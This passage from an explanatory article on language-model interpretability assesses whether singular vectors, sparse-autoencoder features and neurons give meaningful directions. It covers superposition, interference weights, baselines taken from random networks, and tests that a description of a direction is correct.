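A language model then read the texts where each signal was strongest and wrote a short description. To test the description, Franco and colleagues mixed these texts with random ones and asked a model to judge which texts fitted it. They counted a signal as interpretable if the model accepted the strong-signal texts significantly more often than the random ones.

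| Model | Signals | Interpretable | Judge's median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 13,406 | 63% | 0.70 |
| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 50% | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 22,223 | 31% | 0.60 |

For comparison, the median accuracy for features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to find interpretable directions, was 0.76. The success rate was lowest in the largest model, although three models from different families can't establish a trend. The test is also lenient. For a typical Gemma signal, more than 40% of the texts the judge accepted were random. Franco and colleagues say the criterion is meant to separate signal from noise and doesn't fully measure the quality of a description.

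This is good evidence that many of the signals are consistent, but random texts only test the description, not the choice of directions. One could test that choice by rotating the singular vectors at random within the head's subspace and repeating all four steps. If singular vectors are special, it should take more signals to explain the same attention with the rotated directions, and those directions should be harder to describe. The method also selects signals by their effect on attention, so a high success rate wouldn't show that the directions with the largest singular values are the meaningful ones.

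### Choosing directions by their effect

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, tested which singular directions GPT-2 small needs for three tasks. They gave each direction a weight between 0 and 1 and trained these weights to keep the model's predictions the same with as few directions as possible. The tasks were the one with two names, completing a year that must be later than another, and choosing between "he" and "she".

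| Task | Directions kept | Same answer as the full model | Accuracy, reduced and full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 8.7% | 77% | 70% and 79% |
| Later year | 4.8% | 33% | not applicable |
| Pronouns | 3.2% | 86% | 75% and 77% |

The learned selection reproduced the model's predictions much better than keeping the largest singular values, and better than a random baseline. The size of a singular value was therefore a poor indicator of how much its direction mattered for these tasks.

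The percentages make the model look simpler than it is. Ahmad and colleagues switched off the discarded directions only in the query-key products. Elsewhere, they filled those directions with activations from a second, similar prompt that had a different answer. The filled directions could still carry everything the two prompts had in common, such as the grammar of the sentence. The 8.7% is closer to the share of directions needed to tell the two prompts apart than to the share needed to process either of them.

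They also described individual directions in one head that helps with the names task. The first singular direction of its query-key product responds to the first token of any text. The seventh separates names from actions, and the 28th picks out names. Anyone who kept only the few directions before a gap would probably have included the first but missed the 28th.

To test the pronoun directions further, Ahmad and colleagues replaced each gender direction's value with its average in prompts about the other gender and multiplied its singular value, by 20 in some tests. When the multiplier was large enough, nearly all the predicted pronouns flipped. This shows that the directions can control the pronoun, but it is weaker evidence that they normally do, because a twentyfold increase takes the model far outside its usual range. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal reason to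 expect singular directions to match meaningful steps in the computation.

### Two features at 60 degrees

The main reason to doubt such a match is that singular vectors and principal components are always perpendicular, while features needn't be. In the earlier example of two features 60° apart, the principal components matched neither feature. To see why, let f and g be the features' directions, each with length 1, so that f · g = ½. If their strengths vary independently with variance 1, the covariance matrix is

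Σ = ffᵀ + ggᵀ

Applying it to the sum and the difference of the two directions gives

Σ(f + g) = (1 + ½)f + (½ + 1)g = 1.5(f + g)

Σ(f − g) = (1 − ½)f + (½ − 1)g = 0.5(f − g)

The principal components are therefore the sum and difference of f and g. The right singular vectors of a weight matrix are the same two directions if the matrix reads f and g equally strongly and writes them to perpendicular outputs.

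Suppose f means that a text is in French and g means that it is about law. The texts that score highest on the first component are French legal documents, so someone reading them would probably conclude that the network has a feature for French law. The network has no such feature, but the description would still pass a test against random texts.

The error is smaller when one feature dominates. If the strength of f had variance 4, the first component would lie within 7° of f. The second component would still be 37° from g, because it must be perpendicular to the first. A leading direction whose eigenvalue is well above all the others can therefore be close to a real feature, but later directions are less reliable.

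### Superposition and flat spectra

A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features can't all be perpendicular. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several unrelated things. If a two-neuron layer has features along (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons are polysemantic, but rotating the axes by 45° gives each feature its own axis. No rotation can do this for three features in two dimensions.

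Superposition works if only a few features are active at a time. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so 16,000 nearly perpendicular directions can fit. If 20 of them are active with strength 1, they add interference of about √(20/1,000), or 0.14, to a reading along another direction, which is small compared with 1. If all 16,000 were active, the interference would be about 4, too large to detect a feature of strength 1 reliably.

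Now suppose the 16,000 features are equally common, equally strong and independent. The covariance matrix is then proportional to the sum of ffᵀ over the feature directions f. It has the same form as the sample covariance matrix of 16,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions, so the Marchenko-Pastur law applies with c = 1/16. The eigenvalues run from 0.56 to 1.56 times their average, with no gap, and the participation ratio is 941 out of a possible 1,000. With more features, the spectrum would be even flatter.

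The usual tests classify these activations as pure noise, even though each activation vector is a sum of a few meaningful parts. A covariance matrix doesn't record how many features are active at once, so the lack of an eigenvalue gap doesn't show that the activations lack structure.

Sparse autoencoders use that missing information. They learn a large set of directions, which may overlap, and represent each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Anthropic (2023) adopted this approach after concluding that individual neurons aren't natural units for human understanding.

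### Interference weights

Even with the right features, large connections between them can be misleading. Multiplying the matrices along a path through the residual stream gives the direct effect of one component on another, called a virtual weight. The stream has too few dimensions for training to set all the virtual weights independently, so some, called interference weights, end up large only as a side effect of others. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied these in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

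*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) reports interference weights in a real language model, a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But its largest direct virtual weight from "IN" promotes "utions" as the next token, which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

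Turner and colleagues measured each virtual weight's effectiveness (how much removing it would change the model's predictions) and helpfulness (how much removing it would raise the loss), as well as its size. The "utions" weight was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token, because other paths nearly always outweigh it. Across the whole model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, but the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful.

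The largest weights are sometimes informative. For example, one feature that responds to Chinese text had its largest virtual weights on the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But nobody can tell from the weights alone whether the largest ones are informative or misleading.

The study is directly relevant to Millidge and Black's word lists, although it didn't use singular vectors. Multiplying a singular vector by the unembedding gives the virtual weight from that direction to each token, and the list contains the tokens with the largest weights. A word can therefore be at the top of the list even if the direction never affects whether the model predicts it. Ranking the words by effectiveness on real text would be better.

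Removing interference didn't make the small model simple. Deleting the least effective 70% of its virtual weights raised the loss, which was 3.38, by only about 0.01. But the model has about 331 million virtual weights, and nearly half of those in a random sample had positive average helpfulness. Turner and colleagues suspect that the same model would need far fewer connections if it were described in a better basis, meaning a better set of directions.

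### Neurons as the better basis

The neurons of a feed-forward layer may be a better basis than singular vectors. Unlike the coordinates of the residual stream, they are a special set of directions, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately and rotating them before it would change the result. Each neuron also writes to the stream along its own fixed direction. These directions needn't be perpendicular and can outnumber the stream's dimensions, so neurons avoid both restrictions that make singular vectors doubtful.

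Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoder features. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition. The last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, had almost no interpretable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of its neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the general argument as a working hypothesis.

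Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a neuron's meaning. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" in response to questions about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and about the author of a Gospel (John the evangelist). Judged only by what activates it, the neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

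Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether descriptions of neurons predict how they fire, using random directions as baselines. They also kept only the most active neurons for each token in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen part of each layer raised the loss by 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this test on 23 models with the same limit on the loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number grew about twentyfold. So even if every neuron has a clear meaning, an explanation of a single prediction gets longer as models grow.

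If the argument for neurons is right, a network can be interpretable without being low-dimensional. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons that write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. Their directions can't all be orthogonal, and the principal components of the stream will generally mix them, even if each neuron has a clear meaning. The argument doesn't apply to attention, because no nonlinear function acts on the separate coordinates within a head, so the singular vectors of the attention products remain a reasonable place to start.

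### Plausible features in random networks

With any of these methods, a direction may look interpretable without reflecting anything the network learned. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and still obtained many features that looked interpretable. The usual summary scores often failed to show whether an autoencoder had found something the transformer had learned.

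One likely reason is that a random network preserves much of the structure of its input. It gives the token "dog" a vector unlike those of other tokens, so a direction that responds to "dog" is easy to find and describe. The description is correct about the text but doesn't describe anything the network does with it.

Any success rate for singular vectors or neurons should be compared with the rate for an untrained network of the same architecture, using the same text and the same person or model to write the descriptions. If 60% of a trained model's directions pass a test and 50% of an untrained model's do, the result to report is the 10-percentage-point difference.

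### Evidence of meaning

A description should predict how strongly new texts activate the direction. Its writer should settle on the wording before seeing those texts, which should include near misses as well as random examples. For the supposed French law feature, the near misses would be French recipes and English contracts. Both would activate the direction about half as strongly as French legal documents, which would show that the description is wrong.

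The new texts should also be varied, because a description that works on ordinary web text may fail in unexpected situations. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that models can behave in new and harmful ways in such situations.

Interventions provide a different kind of evidence. If a direction's description is right, changing the direction's activity within its normal range should change the behaviour described and leave other behaviour alone. An equally large change along a random direction in the same subspace should not have this effect. When Millidge and Black removed the "fire" direction, the probability of "fire" fell more than when they removed other directions from the same head. This supports the description, but they also found that removing one direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, since other layers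 do similar work. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that neurons' output directions steer a model about as well as trained methods do.

A direction that reflects the task should also reappear when researchers retrain the same architecture from a different random start. Separately trained networks use different coordinates, so researchers can't compare the vectors directly, but they can run both networks on the same texts and check whether some direction in the second responds to the same ones. If the leading subspaces match but the individual directions don't, only the subspace could be meaningful, because its axes can rotate freely when singular values are close. Agreement alone doesn't show that a direction reflects the task, because every network trained on English will have directions that track common words. But a direction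 that appears in only one of ten networks is probably an accident of that training run, even if the words most associated with it seem related.
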